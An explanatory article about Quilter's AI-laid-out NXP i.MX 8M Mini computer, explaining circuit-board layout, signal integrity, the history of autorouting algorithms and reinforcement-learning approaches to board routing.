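# The Quilter computer: an 843-part Linux machine whose circuit boards were laid out by AI

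## What was reported, and how a circuit board is designed

In 2025 the Los Angeles company Quilter used its own software to lay out the two circuit boards of a small Linux computer. A printed circuit board (from here on, a board) is a flat panel with layers of copper wiring, onto which a manufacturer solders electronic parts. The two boards hold 843 parts with 5,141 pins, according to *Design Files*, Quilter's download page for the drawings. VentureBeat reported that Debian Linux started on them at the first attempt. Quilter (2025) announced the machine on December 10 as the world's first computer designed by artificial intelligence, and called the effort Project Speedrun. Later articles, such as *For the First Time, AI Designs a Computer* (Nijhawan, 2026), published on January 14, cover the same announcement.

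Engineers have disputed the word "designed", largely because they disagree about how much of the work behind a board the software did. That work follows a fairly fixed order, and much of it happens before or after the step that Quilter automates.

### The machine

The computer is based on a kit that the chip maker NXP sells to engineers who want to try out its i.MX 8M Mini processor before building it into a product, such as a car's entertainment system or a machine-vision camera. NXP's *Evaluation Kit for the i.MX 8M Mini Applications Processor* lists the kit at $543.20. The processor has four cores running at 1.8 GHz. Quilter's version pairs it with 2 GB of LPDDR4, a low-power working memory, and 32 GB of flash storage.

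The processor, memory and storage sit together on one board, called the module (or system-on-module, SOM). The module plugs into a second board, the baseboard, which carries the connectors. VentureBeat lists Ethernet, USB, HDMI and audio, and Electronics Lab's *Engineer Designs a Computer in One Week With Quilter's "Physics-Driven" AI* also lists an M.2 slot for expansion cards. The HDMI output probably comes from a separate adapter card that plugs into a display connector, as it does on NXP's kit, because Quilter kept the kit's circuit.

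The computer is slow by current standards. Quilter's *Building Firmware for an AI-Laid-out Computer* (2026) describes it running a desktop, a web browser, video calls and the game Doom. However, its four cores are too slow to compress camera video for a live call, so the engineers had to use a dedicated video circuit inside the chip for this. According to the article, the engineers assembled the operating system from NXP's Linux software and packaged it in Debian's format, so press reports that call it "Debian" may be slightly imprecise.

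### From an idea to a working board

Suppose an engineer wants a board that measures temperature and sends the reading down a cable. The engineer starts by choosing parts: a sensor chip with three contacts (power, ground and data) and a connector with three contacts to match. The chip's datasheet will almost certainly specify a third part, a bypass capacitor, which stores a small amount of charge between the chip's power contact and ground. When the chip suddenly draws more current, the capacitor supplies it before the more distant power supply can respond. Big chips need many of these capacitors. NXP's *i.MX 8M Mini Hardware Developer's Guide* (2019) lists 56 around the processor alone, which helps explain why a computer with a handful of large chips has 843 parts.

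Next comes the schematic, the logical diagram of the circuit. It records which parts the circuit uses and which pins connect to which. A pin is one contact of a part, and a net is a set of pins that must be connected. The temperature board has eight pins in three nets:

- Power: the connector's first pin, the chip's power pin and one end of the capacitor.
- Ground: the connector's second pin, the chip's ground pin and the other end of the capacitor.
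- Data: the connector's third pin and the chip's data pin.

(VentureBeat counts each of the Quilter computer's 5,141 pins as a connection. The number of connections is smaller, because each one joins at least two pins.) A schematic doesn't specify where the parts go on the board. An engineer can draw the capacitor in the far corner of the page without changing the circuit.

Layout turns this diagram into a physical drawing, and it involves two tasks. Placement means deciding where each part sits on the board. The connector goes at the edge, because a cable has to reach it, and the capacitor goes right beside the chip's power pin. Engineers measure such distances in mils, or thousandths of an inch (about 0.025 mm). NXP wants the small bypass capacitors for its processor less than 50 mils (a little over a millimeter) from the holes that bring in power.

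Routing means drawing the copper connections between the placed parts. A copper line on one layer is called a trace. A trace that has to cross another moves to a different layer through a via, a plated hole that joins layers. For power and ground, engineers often fill a whole area with copper, called a copper pour, instead of drawing a line. An autorouter is a program that routes a board after somebody has placed the parts. The usual measure of its success is the completion rate, the share of required connections it has made. The temperature board requires five connections: two to join the three power pins, two for ground and one for data. The board will not work if the program makes only four of them, a completion rate of 80 percent.

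Real computers are much more crowded. According to NXP's *i.MX 8M Mini Migration Guide* (2019), the i.MX 8M Mini has 485 contacts, half a millimeter apart, on the underside of a package 14 mm square. Short traces and vias must first lead the signals out from under the chip, which engineers call fanout. One or two layers of copper do not leave enough room for this. NXP recommends at least eight, and both of Quilter's boards have eight. The order, thickness and material of the layers are called the stack-up. The board in NXP's own module is 1.2 mm thick, and its layers are, in order, signal, ground, signal, ground, power, power, ground and signal.

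Then a program runs a design rule check (DRC), which tests whether copper widths, gaps and holes obey the manufacturing rules the engineer has set. For example, a trace too close to its neighbor fails. The check covers only geometry, so a board can pass it and still not work. Quilter's software also runs what the company calls physics rule checks, which automatically test electrical properties such as impedance and matched lengths.

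The finished files go to a manufacturer, who etches the copper pattern of each layer, presses the layers together with insulation between them, and drills and plates the holes. Finer detail costs more to manufacture. VentureBeat reports that the narrowest traces on Quilter's module are 2 mil wide, which requires an advanced process called high-density interconnect. According to NXP's guide, 3.2 mil traces and ordinary drilled holes are enough to bring out all of the processor's signals, so Quilter's module seems to have needed a more demanding process than NXP's. The board then goes to assembly, where machines place the parts on it and solder them down.

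The last step is bring-up, the first powering and testing of a new board. In NXP's checklist for this processor, the engineer first inspects the board for misplaced or rotated parts. The engineer then measures every supply voltage close to the processor, confirms that the supplies come on in the right order, checks the clock signals, and later tests the memory by writing a few words of data and reading them back. NXP also advises using a power supply with a current limit so that a short circuit does not destroy the board. If bring-up exposes a fault in the layout, the team corrects it and orders a new version, called a respin. Quilter, which sells a product meant to address this problem, says only about 10 percent of first versions work.

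### Why the shape of the copper matters

In a schematic, the line between two pins is a perfect conductor with no length. Real copper has resistance, and signals take time to travel along it. These effects hardly matter for the temperature board, but they determine whether a computer will start if its processor exchanges data with its memory three billion times a second on each line.

Power is the simplest case. The voltage lost along a conductor equals the current times the resistance, and NXP allows a loss of at most 2 percent, preferably 1, between the supply and the processor. The four cores can draw 2.2 amperes at as little as 0.85 volts. Two percent of 0.85 volts is 17 millivolts, so at 2.2 amperes the entire path can have a resistance of at most 7.7 thousandths of an ohm. One inch of trace 3.2 mil wide, in copper of a common thickness (35 micrometers), has about twenty times that resistance,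 so power travels through wide pours and sometimes takes up whole layers.

Fast signals bring in impedance. Such a signal moves down a trace as a wave, and its impedance is the ratio of the wave's voltage to its current. The width of the trace sets it, along with the insulation and the distance to the nearest copper plane. Where the impedance changes from Z₁ to Z₂, a fraction of the wave bounces back:

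$$\frac{Z_2 - Z_1}{Z_2 + Z_1}$$

If a trace narrows enough to raise its impedance from 50 to 60 ohms, it reflects 10/110, or about 9 percent, of the voltage. The reflection overlaps with later bits, and enough reflections make the receiver misread those bits. NXP specifies 50 ohms for most single traces, to within 10 percent. Forks in a trace also cause reflections, so Microchip's *Routing Recommendation* for LPDDR4 memory advises short branches.

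A changing current in one trace also induces a small voltage in neighboring traces. This is called crosstalk, and the main way to reduce it is to space the traces farther apart. NXP wants the gap between high-speed memory traces to be at least twice the width of a trace. At this memory speed, a badly designed via can cause more crosstalk than the traces do, so NXP allows no more than two vias on each memory trace.

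Return paths are easier to overlook, since a schematic hardly shows them. Current flows in a loop, and at high frequency the current in a trace returns through the copper plane directly underneath. If that plane has a slot in it, perhaps to make room for a row of vias, the returning current has to go around the slot, which causes reflections and more crosstalk. An ordinary design rule check may well pass such a board, because every width and gap in it can still meet the rules.

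The remaining constraint is timing. At 3,000 million transfers a second, each bit lasts 333 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), and NXP requires the data signals in a group of eight to arrive within 10 picoseconds of the timing signal that accompanies them. NXP's guide equates a delay of 150 picoseconds with about 900 mil (23 mm) of trace. A signal therefore covers about 6 mil per picosecond, roughly half the speed of light, and 10 picoseconds corresponds to 60 mil, or 1.5 mm. A bit on a data trace 300 mil longer than the timing trace arrives 50 picoseconds late, five times the allowance.

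The remedy is length matching, which means adjusting traces so that related signals arrive at nearly the same time. Engineers can't shorten a trace that is already direct, so they lengthen the shorter ones, typically by adding bends, as Texas Instruments' *Data Group Routing Specification* (2023) explains. They also have to account for the time each signal spends inside the processor's package, so matched traces can differ in length on the board. On NXP's module, one data signal takes 94 picoseconds on the board and 40 in the package, while another in the same group takes 76 and 58. Both take about 135 picoseconds in total because the designer made the first trace around 100 mil longer than the second.

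These demands also conflict. Added bends take up space that should stay empty to limit crosstalk, and a via that gets a trace past an obstacle adds delay and crosstalk. NXP expects the people who lay out this memory to have training and experience at such speeds, and recommends that they simulate the wiring before ordering boards. It advises anyone who cannot do so to copy NXP's entire memory layout, including the stack-up.

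### The step that Quilter's project covered

Project Speedrun was about layout. NXP had already chosen the parts, drawn the schematic and split the circuit between a module and a baseboard. It publishes this work as a reference design, a complete working design that customers may copy or adapt. Quilter explains in *Preparing an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) that it kept NXP's schematic identical so that if the boards failed, the layout would be to blame. SlashGear's *This AI Designed An 843-Part Computer* says the machine went from concept to running computer in less than a week, but the concept was older, since NXP was already publishing guidance based on its own boards in 2019.

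Engineers also worked on the layout. They prepared the input and fixed some positions before the software ran, and they corrected its layout afterward, a step called cleanup. Sierra Circuits, a Californian manufacturer, then made the boards. Quilter did not attempt the steps before layout, though Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) reports that a general-purpose model did them eleven months later. Quilter also started with evidence that the designer of a new product doesn't have, because NXP's boards had already shown that this circuit works and fits on two eight-layer boards.

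## Automatic routing before Quilter, from 1961 to the 2010s

Companies have sold autorouters since the 1970s, yet many board designers still prefer to route by hand. Quilter's *The PCB Autorouter Was the Right Idea* (2026) and DeepPCB's *The 60-Year Routing Problem Nobody Solved* are two of the more detailed histories of how this came about. Both companies sell newer layout software, so they have an interest in making older programs look bad. The original papers support much of what the companies write but also report some successes that both histories leave out.

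### Lee's algorithm

Many autorouters descend from a procedure that C. Y. Lee of Bell Telephone Laboratories published in 1961 in *An Algorithm for Path Connections and Its Applications*. Lee asked whether a computer could efficiently find paths in wiring diagrams, logic drawings and route planning, and programmed the shortest-path version of the procedure on an IBM 704.

The program divides the board into square cells. Suppose it has to connect pin S to pin T on a single layer of four rows and five columns. The # cells are an obstacle, and the pins P and Q belong to another net, so the trace can't pass through them either. The program writes 1 in every free cell that shares a side with S, then 2 in every empty cell next to a 1, and so on until it reaches T:

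```
P  2  3  4  Q
S  1  #  5  T
1  2  #  6  .
2  3  4  5  6
```

T gets the number 6, so the shortest path has six steps. To find that path, the program starts at T and steps to a neighboring 5, then to a 4, and so on down to S. It then erases the numbers and marks the cells on the path as occupied. On a board with several layers, the numbering also spreads up and down through vias, and a step through a via usually counts for more than a step within a layer.

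This procedure always finds a shortest path if any path exists. Its weaknesses, which Jiang lists in a set of university lecture slides, are that it is slow and needs a lot of memory on dense layouts. But the guarantee also covers only one connection at a time. Here is the same grid after the program has routed S–T first (left), and after it has routed P–Q first (right):

```
S–T first            P–Q first
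P  *  *  *  Q        P  o  o  o  Q
S  *  #  *  T        S  .  #  .  T
.  .  #  .  .        *  .  #  .  *
.  .  .  .  .        *  *  *  *  *
```

On the left, P has no free neighbor, so the program can't connect it to anything. On the right, both connections fit, although S–T now takes eight steps instead of six. Programs typically sorted the connections, for example by length, to improve the odds of a good order, but there may be no order that works. Rosenberg (1987) explains in *A New Iterative Supply/Demand Router with Rip-Up Capability for Printed Circuit Boards* that this is because a router of this kind is greedy, giving each connection the best path still available and never changing that path to make room for a later one.

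### What later methods added

In rip-up and retry, a router that can't complete a connection deletes the traces blocking it, routes the connection, and then looks for new paths for the deleted traces. On the grid above, it would delete S–T, run P–Q along the top, and send S–T around the bottom. *Performance of Interconnection Rip-Up and Reroute Strategies* (Dees and Smith, 1981) points out that each removal creates new wiring to do. On a crowded board, the replacement for one trace may displace another, which displaces a third. Success also depends on which traces the router removes and the order in which it replaces them, so the ordering problem remains.

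Rosenberg, of AT&T Bell Laboratories, tried to avoid routing nets in a set order. The program first routes every net as if the others did not exist, so traces may overlap. It then raises the penalty for each grid point that more than one net uses, and reroutes all the nets with the new penalties. If overlaps remain after a set number of rounds, the program removes enough nets to clear them, freezes the rest and tries again with the removed ones. On six two-layer boards, it averaged 6.8 percent higher completion than a Lee-type router.

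The best-known version of this idea, negotiated congestion, came eight years later and was meant for chips. McMurchie and Ebeling, in *PathFinder* (1995), routed signals through FPGAs, which are chips with ready-made internal wires that the customer joins up by setting switches. Each wire *n* has a cost:

$$c_n = (b_n + h_n)\,p_n$$

Here $b_n$ is a base cost, set to the wire's delay, $h_n$ grows with every round in which several signals share the wire, and $p_n$ depends on how many other signals are currently using it. Sharing carries no penalty in the first round, and the penalty then rises gradually. If it rises too abruptly, signals move to high-cost routes and create congestion elsewhere.

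A small example from McMurchie and Ebeling shows why the history term $h_n$ is necessary. Three wires, A, B and C, each have room for one signal. Signal 1 can use A at a cost of 4 or B at a cost of 2. Signal 2 can use B at a cost of 4 or C at a cost of 2. Signal 3 can only use C. If every signal takes its lowest-cost route, signals 2 and 3 collide on C. The solution is to put signal 2 on B and signal 1 on A, but a rip-up router would struggle to find it, because signal 1 isn't part of the collision and there is no obvious reason to move it. In PathFinder, the cost of C rises until signal 2 moves to B. Signals 1 and 2 then collide on B, so its cost rises too, until signal 1 moves to A.

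A separate line of work addressed the grid. Halving the width of the cells quadruples their number. A board of 17.25 square inches has about 43,000 cells per layer on a 20-mil grid and about 17 million on a 1-mil grid, which was far too many for a 1980s computer to handle comfortably. *A Method for Gridless Routing of Printed Circuit Boards* (Finch, Mackenzie and colleagues, 1985) described a router without fixed cells. The router grows a rectangle outward from a pin until it hits obstacles, then grows more rectangles from the first one's open edges until it reaches the target. It then chooses the trace's path within those rectangles. The amount of data therefore depends on the number of objects on the board, and hardly at all on how fine the detail is.

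Finch and colleagues also let the router return an illegal path, at a penalty, when it found no legal one, and corrected such paths in later passes. They tested this on a two-layer board of the same 17.25 square inches, with 285 connections. An ordinary single pass completed 96.8 percent of the connections in 13 minutes. The first pass of the new method made only 95.1 percent legally, but the second reached 100 percent, after just under half an hour in total. Two further passes reduced the number of vias from 93 to 83.

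Specctra, which Cooper & Chyan Technology launched in 1989, was the commercial breakthrough for this approach. Finch and colleagues had described a gridless router four years earlier and offered it on two makes of computer, although Shaughnessy calls Specctra the first in *The Shaughnessy Report*, a trade magazine column from June 2025. Specctra was a shape-based router that represented every pad, trace and via as a polygon. This suited boards whose parts had contacts at many different spacings, which fit badly on any single grid. The router could also push existing traces aside to make room for a new one. Cadence, one of the largest makers of design software, bought the company in 1997 and built the router into its own layout program.

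Topological routing postpones the geometry even further. According to Altium's *Topological Autorouting*, a router of this type maps the relative positions of the obstacles without their coordinates. For the grid above, its plan might be "P–Q passes above the obstacle, S–T passes below it". A separate step converts the plan to copper. In SURF, a system from the University of California, Santa Cruz, each wire behaves like a rubber band stretched around the obstacles, and Staepelaere, Jue and colleagues (1993), in *SURF*, call this flexibility the system's main strength. A plan may not fit once the wires have real widths, and Yu and Dai (1997), in *Fast and Incremental Routability Check of A Topological Routing*, note that even checking whether it fits takes a long time. The idea also reached circuit boards. Wadland, Gillmor and colleagues (2006), in *Method and mechanism for implementing automated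 PCB routing*, a Cadence patent application, describe a board router that makes repeated topological passes over all the nets.

### Placement, and why the problem is so hard

All these methods assume that somebody has already placed the parts, but a slightly different placement can make the routing much easier. If the obstacle in the small grid sat one row lower, S–T could run straight across the second row and P–Q straight across the first, in four steps each. Neither would block the other, so the routing order wouldn't matter.

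A placement program can't easily predict this. Abboud, Grötschel and Koch (2007), in *Mathematical methods for physical layout of printed circuit boards*, explain that such programs usually try to minimize total wire length, which they have to estimate because the wires don't exist yet. One common estimate for each net is half the perimeter of a box drawn around its pins. In the small grid, this gives four steps per net, or eight in total, wherever the obstacle is. The true total is twelve with the obstacle in its original position and eight with it one row lower. Finch and colleagues wrote that the only real test of a placement was to try routing it, which is one reason they wanted a fast router.

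Abboud and colleagues say that a program would ideally place and route in one step, but that in practice programs do the two in sequence because each is already so difficult. Quilter later made solving them together a central aim of its software. Placement and routing are both NP-hard in their usual forms, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case in a reasonable time as boards get larger, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one. The number of possible placements grows quickly, from about 3.6 million for 10 parts in 10 positions to about 2.4 billion billion for 20 parts in 20 positions.

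Even finding the shortest copper tree that joins several pins of a single net is NP-hard. With many nets, it is hard to decide whether a complete routing exists at all. So when an autorouter stops at 97 percent, its user generally can't tell whether the board can't be fully routed or the program failed to find a solution.

These results are about the worst case, and real boards are often easier. The vast majority of nets on a board have only two pins, which Abboud and colleagues think is an important reason why simple methods work as well as they do. Perhaps the more serious obstacle is that engineers design harder boards as routers improve. Abboud and colleagues quote Jeremy Dion, who wrote a router at Digital Equipment Corporation: "A better program will simply encourage engineers to design harder problems."

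### Why chips went a different way

*Grid Routing* (Sait and Youssef, 1995) says that routing programs were first used for circuit boards, but that by 1995 they were used mainly in chip design. Quilter and DeepPCB both explain this mainly by chips being more regular than boards. On a chip, each layer has a preferred direction, traces turn at right angles, and parts come from a standard library. On a board, traces can run at any angle and parts come in thousands of packages.

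Vias also take up relatively more space on boards than in chips, where a via is about as wide as the trace it connects. Quilter cites one large board manufacturer whose traces can be 0.09 mm wide but whose vias need a copper pad at least 0.25 mm across, so each change of layer takes up nearly three times the width of the trace. DeepPCB adds that a chip factory publishes a complete book of design rules, while each board manufacturer has slightly different capabilities, some of which it never writes down.

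Shaughnessy gives a simpler reason, which is that chip designers had no choice but to use autorouters. Routing billions of transistors by hand would take years, whereas a designer can route even a complex board by hand in hours or days. This seems at least as important as regularity. Chip designers had to work around the faults of an imperfect autorouter, while board designers could turn it off.

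### Why designers turned it off

In 26 years of covering board design, Shaughnessy has met about 25 designers who admit to using autorouters regularly. The usual complaints are that setting up an autorouter takes as long as routing by hand, that cleanup takes longer than the routing did, and that the result is ugly.

Some of this goes back to the first programs. I-Connect007's *Why Autorouters Don't Work* (2015), a column by a designer who defends autorouters, describes leaving one to run on a MicroVAX over the weekend and finding the board half finished on Monday. These programs also used too many vias and wasted space, because they kept strictly to horizontal traces on some layers and vertical ones on others. Later versions were better but needed more instructions. Altium (2016), which sells layout software and was advertising a new routing tool, wrote that configuring an autorouter still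 took longer than routing manually. According to Altium, autorouters also fit poorly with how designers work, because designers plan the routing in their heads while placing the parts, and the program has no access to that plan.

Makers of automatic routers advertised completion rates, which can be misleading. The single-pass router that Finch and colleagues tested completed 96.8 percent of 285 connections, leaving 9 unmade. Those 9 are likely to be the hardest, since the other 276 have taken the space, and a person may have to move a lot of copper to fit them in. The method it was compared with completed fewer connections on its first pass but went on to finish the board.

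A board with every connection made can still fail because of reflections or crosstalk. Quilter argues that traditional autorouters followed a fixed ranking of rules (keep these traces apart, use few vias, route power first) and had no way to calculate how a particular choice would affect the circuit.

This is probably fair for many commercial programs but too broad for the field as a whole. PathFinder recalculated signal delays in every round and gave the slowest paths the most direct routes. Abboud and colleagues cite a board router by Schmidt and others (1995) that accounted for electromagnetic interference, and a method by Ozdal and Wong (2004) for matching the lengths of a group of traces. Researchers had dealt with individual electrical effects well before Quilter, but a designer needed a program that handled all of them on the same board.

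The complaint about looks is partly a matter of taste. Designers expect traces to run at multiples of 45 degrees, but Quilter, which has to satisfy the same customers, says this is mostly a convention left over from early drawing software. Odd angles rarely cause electrical harm. However, designers have to read a layout to review and correct it, so tidiness may have more practical value than Quilter allows.

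### The case for autorouters

The defenders think designers are judging the wrong programs. I-Connect007's columnist blames a mindset that comes from people who have used only the limited routers in entry-level tools. *Adventures in Autorouting* (2017) gives this some support. In it, a designer left Freerouting, a free open-source autorouter that some AI models were still using in 2026, to run overnight. It produced hundreds of rule violations and left many nets unrouted, though the designer said an unsuitable version or a setup mistake might have been to blame. The designer found that TopoR and, to a lesser extent, DipTrace were useful and saved time.

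Some early autorouters also succeeded on difficult boards. *Fast Printed Circuit Board Routing* (Dion, 1987) reported completely automatic routing of high-density boards in a few minutes. It is hard to know how typical this was because, according to Abboud and colleagues, there were no realistic public test boards, vendors tuned their programs to particular customers, and every research group showed its own method winning on its own examples. The evidence against autorouters is also weak, consisting mostly of anecdotes and marketing from companies selling newer products.

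The two sides agree more about where autorouters are useful. Quilter accepts that they work on simple boards, on connections that aren't electrically critical, and for a quick first check of whether a placement is feasible. For harder boards, according to Quilter's summary of its documentation, Altium advises designers to route and lock the critical nets first, draw differential pairs (two traces that carry one signal as opposite voltages) by hand, and set the rules for widths, gaps and vias before running the autorouter on the rest. Shaughnessy sees more designers, especially younger ones, combining manual and automatic routing in this way.

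## Quilter's layout software, from the Arduino copy of 2023 to 2025

Unlike an autorouter, Quilter's software also places the parts, and the company aims to automate layout completely. Sergiy Nesterenko, an engineer who previously worked at SpaceX, founded Quilter and runs it. The company opened a public test version in mid-February 2024. In October 2025 the venture firm Index Ventures led a funding round for Quilter. The firm's *A New Era for Electronics Design* (2025) gives the sum raised as $25.5 million and describes a team of about two dozen people. VentureBeat puts Quilter's total funding at more than $40 million.

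### Test boards and faster routing

Quilter measures its progress by building harder boards each year. In 2023 it recreated the Arduino Uno, a simple microcontroller board popular with hobbyists. In 2024 it built a test board on which an FPGA reads from and writes to 32 accelerometers at once. Quilter chose the NXP computer for 2025 because it combines fast memory, a processor with a dense grid of contacts, and many different interfaces. But Quilter's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) calls a multi-sensor board, probably the one from 2024, more typical of what customers use the software for. Most of them want test equipment quickly and don't much mind if a skilled designer could have made it smaller.

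The early software was slow. Quilter (2024) reported in April that routing took about 4.5 hours on average when the test version launched, and a whole job about 6.5 hours. The company moved the local routing module, one of the software's five modules, from Python to C++, a faster programming language, and improved its algorithm. This cut routing to 41 minutes and the whole job to 1 hour 41 minutes. Quilter later rebuilt the module that plans the general course of major traces, and said that routing had become 27 times faster since launch and whole jobs 9.4 times faster. If the averages are comparable, routing then took about 10 minutes in a job of about 40 minutes. By that time, in a typical successful job, the software explored 48 designs and finished 20 of them with every connection made and no rule violations. All these figures come from Quilter, and at least the April ones are from a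 private set of test boards.

Speed also affects quality, because a faster router can test more placements. The average completion rate on unfinished test boards rose from 93.4 to 98.4 percent after the April rewrite. Quilter also claimed that routing seven times faster would make the software improve seven times faster in training. That is probably an overestimate, because routing is only part of the work and whole jobs had become only 3.6 times faster.

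### Layout as reinforcement learning

Ben Jordan of Quilter, in an interview with I-Connect007 Magazine (2026), dates the idea of using neural networks for routing to at least the 1970s and mentions a product called NeuroRoute that came out in 1995. Quilter's software uses reinforcement learning, in which a program makes a series of decisions, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat decisions that led to high scores. The program can begin with random decisions and doesn't need finished boards to copy.

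In the usual terms of reinforcement learning, laying out the small temperature board (a sensor chip, a connector and a bypass capacitor) would look like this:

- The state is everything on the board at a given moment: its outline, the parts placed so far, the copper drawn so far, and the connections still missing.
- An action is a single decision, such as putting the capacitor in a particular spot or drawing a trace to a particular pin.
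- The policy, usually a neural network, gives each possible action in a given state a probability. Training changes these probabilities.
- The reward is the score.

The reward often comes late, which makes it hard to determine which action caused a bad result. Suppose the program puts the capacitor where the data trace will need to go. The problem appears only when the program tries to draw that trace, perhaps many actions later, and finds no path. A common remedy is to train a second network to predict the final score from an unfinished board. If the prediction drops right after the program places the capacitor, training makes that action less likely.

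A simple reward for a finished layout might be:

$$R = -(100\,U + 100\,V + E)$$

$U$ is the number of unfinished connections, $V$ is the number of design rule violations, and $E$ is an electrical penalty. Here, $E$ is the number of mils by which the distance from the capacitor to the chip's power pin exceeds 50. This formula is only an illustration and is not Quilter's own, which the company has not published. It would score three layouts of the temperature board as follows:

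| Layout | Unfinished connections | Rule violations | Capacitor distance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 90 mil | −40 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 30 mil | −100 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 45 mil | 0 |

If the penalty for an unfinished connection were only 30 points, B would score −30 and beat A, so training would favor a board that can't work over one that probably can. A realistic reward also needs many electrical terms, and somebody has to set their weights by deciding, for example, how much extra capacitor distance is as bad as an impedance error of one ohm.

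Song, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *PCBWorld*, published a reward that researchers can inspect. They work at LG AI Research and built a training environment on KiCad, a free layout program. Their program routes boards whose parts are already in place, and each state of the board has a score $Q$:

$$Q = -(D + aL + bN)$$

The penalty $D$ grows with the number of rule violations, $L$ is the total length of the traces, $N$ is the number of vias, and $a$ and $b$ are weights. After each action, the program receives the change in $Q$ as its reward. These rewards add up to the difference in $Q$ between the finished board and the bare one, so the best policy is the same as with a single reward at the end, but feedback on mistakes comes sooner. On ten real boards with 31 to 100 pads (the copper contacts for the parts' pins), the version with step-by-step rewards routed 45 percent without faults, against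 38 percent for the version with only a final reward. Ten boards is a small sample, but the step-by-step version also had the better average score on all three of the study's test sets.

When Song and colleagues raised the via weight from 0 to 0.1, so that the formula counted vias, the average number of vias fell from 4.06 to 2.27. Little discouraged the program from producing layouts with crosstalk, because the formula has no term for it and the spacing rules limit it only indirectly.

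Some earlier programs moved a trace one grid cell at a time, so a finer grid required more decisions for the same trace. In the PCBWorld tests, one such program broke down on a grid of 100 by 100 cells and another at 200 by 200. A program that drew whole segments still made nearly all the connections on finer grids.

### How the software handles a board

Quilter describes its software as combining reinforcement learning with conventional methods. In the first step, which the company calls circuit comprehension, the software reads the schematic and the board file and works out which parts and nets need special treatment. For example, if the schematic shows a capacitor wired directly to pin 12 of a microcontroller, the software assigns the capacitor to that pin and tries to place it nearby. Jordan says this detection relies on heuristics (hand-written rules of thumb).

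The software also recognizes differential pairs, crystal oscillators and switching converters (circuits that change one voltage into another). However, according to Quilter's *Define physics constraints*, the engineer has to specify impedance-controlled nets and the length matching of memory signals. Quilter says the software treats any signal without a stated requirement as generic.

The software then searches for layouts. It uses reinforcement learning to propose decisions where there are too many possibilities to check. According to the release notes for Quilter version 0.5.0, a "reinforcement learning placer" positions the parts. The software fully routes every promising placement. It calculates answers where it can. For example, a solver works out the correct spacing between the two traces of a differential pair from the stack-up and the target impedance. This seems sensible, since a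 reinforcement learning policy would need many attempts to approximate what a solver can calculate directly.

The software needs a lot of computing power. Quilter says that its model learns from millions of practice layouts, and that each job places, routes and checks many candidate layouts at the same time on Amazon's cloud. Customers who run the software privately need Nvidia graphics processors with at least 16 GB of memory.

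The customer receives a ranked list of candidate layouts. Quilter's *The First RL Engine for PCB Layout* says that a job generates dozens or hundreds of them, and that the ranking considers the completion rate, design rule violations (the software allows none), physics rule checks, how well the board suits a real manufacturer, and the use of layers, vias and copper. Quilter's documentation says the company counts a layout that isn't fully routed as a failure. VentureBeat reports a completion rate of about 98 percent for the computer's boards, so by that standard they were failures when they left the software.

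In 2025 the software also tried several stack-ups within a job, which the documentation presents as one of its main advantages. Quilter dropped the feature in March 2026, explaining in its *Changelog* (2026) that customers usually know which stack-up they need.

### Physics rule checks

Quilter's physics rule checks cover properties that an ordinary design rule check often misses. They test whether:

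- a trace has the right width for its target impedance or its current;
- a ground plane runs under impedance-controlled traces and differential pairs;
- the two traces of a differential pair match in length and keep their spacing;
- bypass capacitors, oscillators and switching converters sit close enough to the pins they serve.

The software runs these checks on every candidate and shows the engineer which ones failed. The list has grown since Quilter's first set, which covered differential pairs, high-current nets and bypass capacitors, but not yet ground planes.

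A Quilter help page says that most of the software's checks are geometric and follow the habits of experienced designers. One example is the "three widths rule", which keeps neighboring traces about three trace widths apart to limit crosstalk. The page adds that full simulations of signals, power, heat and interference were still in development. Quilter's marketing suggests a larger role for physics. The company's FAQ says the software evaluates layouts through "detailed physics simulations", and I-Connect007's report of the October 2025 funding round repeats the description of a system "trained on fundamental physics rather than human patterns", although rules of thumb like the three widths rule come from human designers. The help page is probably closer to the truth, because it is more specific and less flattering to the company.

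With most layout programs, an engineer has to convert a requirement such as "50 ohms" into a trace width for each layer, but Quilter's software does this itself. Quilter has also improved its physics calculations since the computer project. In April 2026 it began calculating impedance with Simbeor, an established commercial solver, and in August it released a test version of a simulation that shows how much voltage is lost across a copper pour. The software did not yet use the simulation's results to draw better pours.

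A board that passes the checks may still break the rules on electromagnetic interference, which limit how much radio noise a product may emit and require it to keep working when other equipment emits some. Quilter says that it doesn't verify compliance and that the customer remains responsible for testing. A layout program could hardly promise compliance, since emissions also depend on the product's case, cables and software.

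### The case against copying human boards

Nesterenko told VentureBeat that the obvious alternative, training a neural network on boards designed by people, wouldn't work well because companies keep their best designs secret, human designers often make mistakes, and a program that copies people can't become better than they are.

The data really are scarce. According to Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, public collections hold only about a thousand boards each, and most show only the finished board and not the steps that led to it. But this LG AI Research team found a way around the problem. Their program generates synthetic boards by adding one pad at a time, and keeps a pad only if a search can connect it without breaking a rule. Every board therefore comes with a list of steps that routes it. They made 100,000 of these boards, using statistics from just 142 real ones, and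 trained a network first to imitate the steps and then to improve by reinforcement learning. They tested it on 141 other real boards, each with two layers and 31 to 100 pads:

| Method | Boards with no faults | Connections made | Seconds per board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 38.0% | 92.0% | not given |
| Imitation only | 43.1% | 81.7% | not given |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 67.2% | 91.7% | 15.5 |
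| The same, best of three attempts | 79.8% | 95.9% | 47.6 |
| Freerouting (conventional autorouter) | 65.6% | 96.8% | 45.6 |

The combination did far better than reinforcement learning alone on the same training boards. This is probably the best published evidence against learning layout entirely from scratch, although the examples came from a search program, not human designers. However, the trained network used more vias than Freerouting. When the network had three attempts, it used 9.1 per board, against 4.1 for Freerouting.

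The argument about human mistakes is weaker. Even if most first versions of a board fail, a company could train on the final versions, which work. It could also filter its examples, as Song and colleagues did by keeping only boards that passed every check when the program replayed the steps.

The human ceiling applies to a program that only imitates. A program that imitates first and then learns by trial and error can go further. In the LG experiment, the trial-and-error stage raised the share of faultless boards by 24 percentage points. The ceiling also doesn't seem to be currently holding Quilter back. In November 2026, Quilter's documentation still said that its software typically can't design boards as well as skilled humans, so reaching their level would be a big improvement.

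Human layouts can also help without being copied directly. In *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) study the placement of circuit blocks on chips, where programs are mostly trained with a reward for short wires. They blame this reward for most of the gap between programs and experts, and instead derive a reward from finished expert layouts. They report that their method can learn from even a single design. If this carries over to boards, a few good human layouts might help set the weights that are hard to choose by hand.

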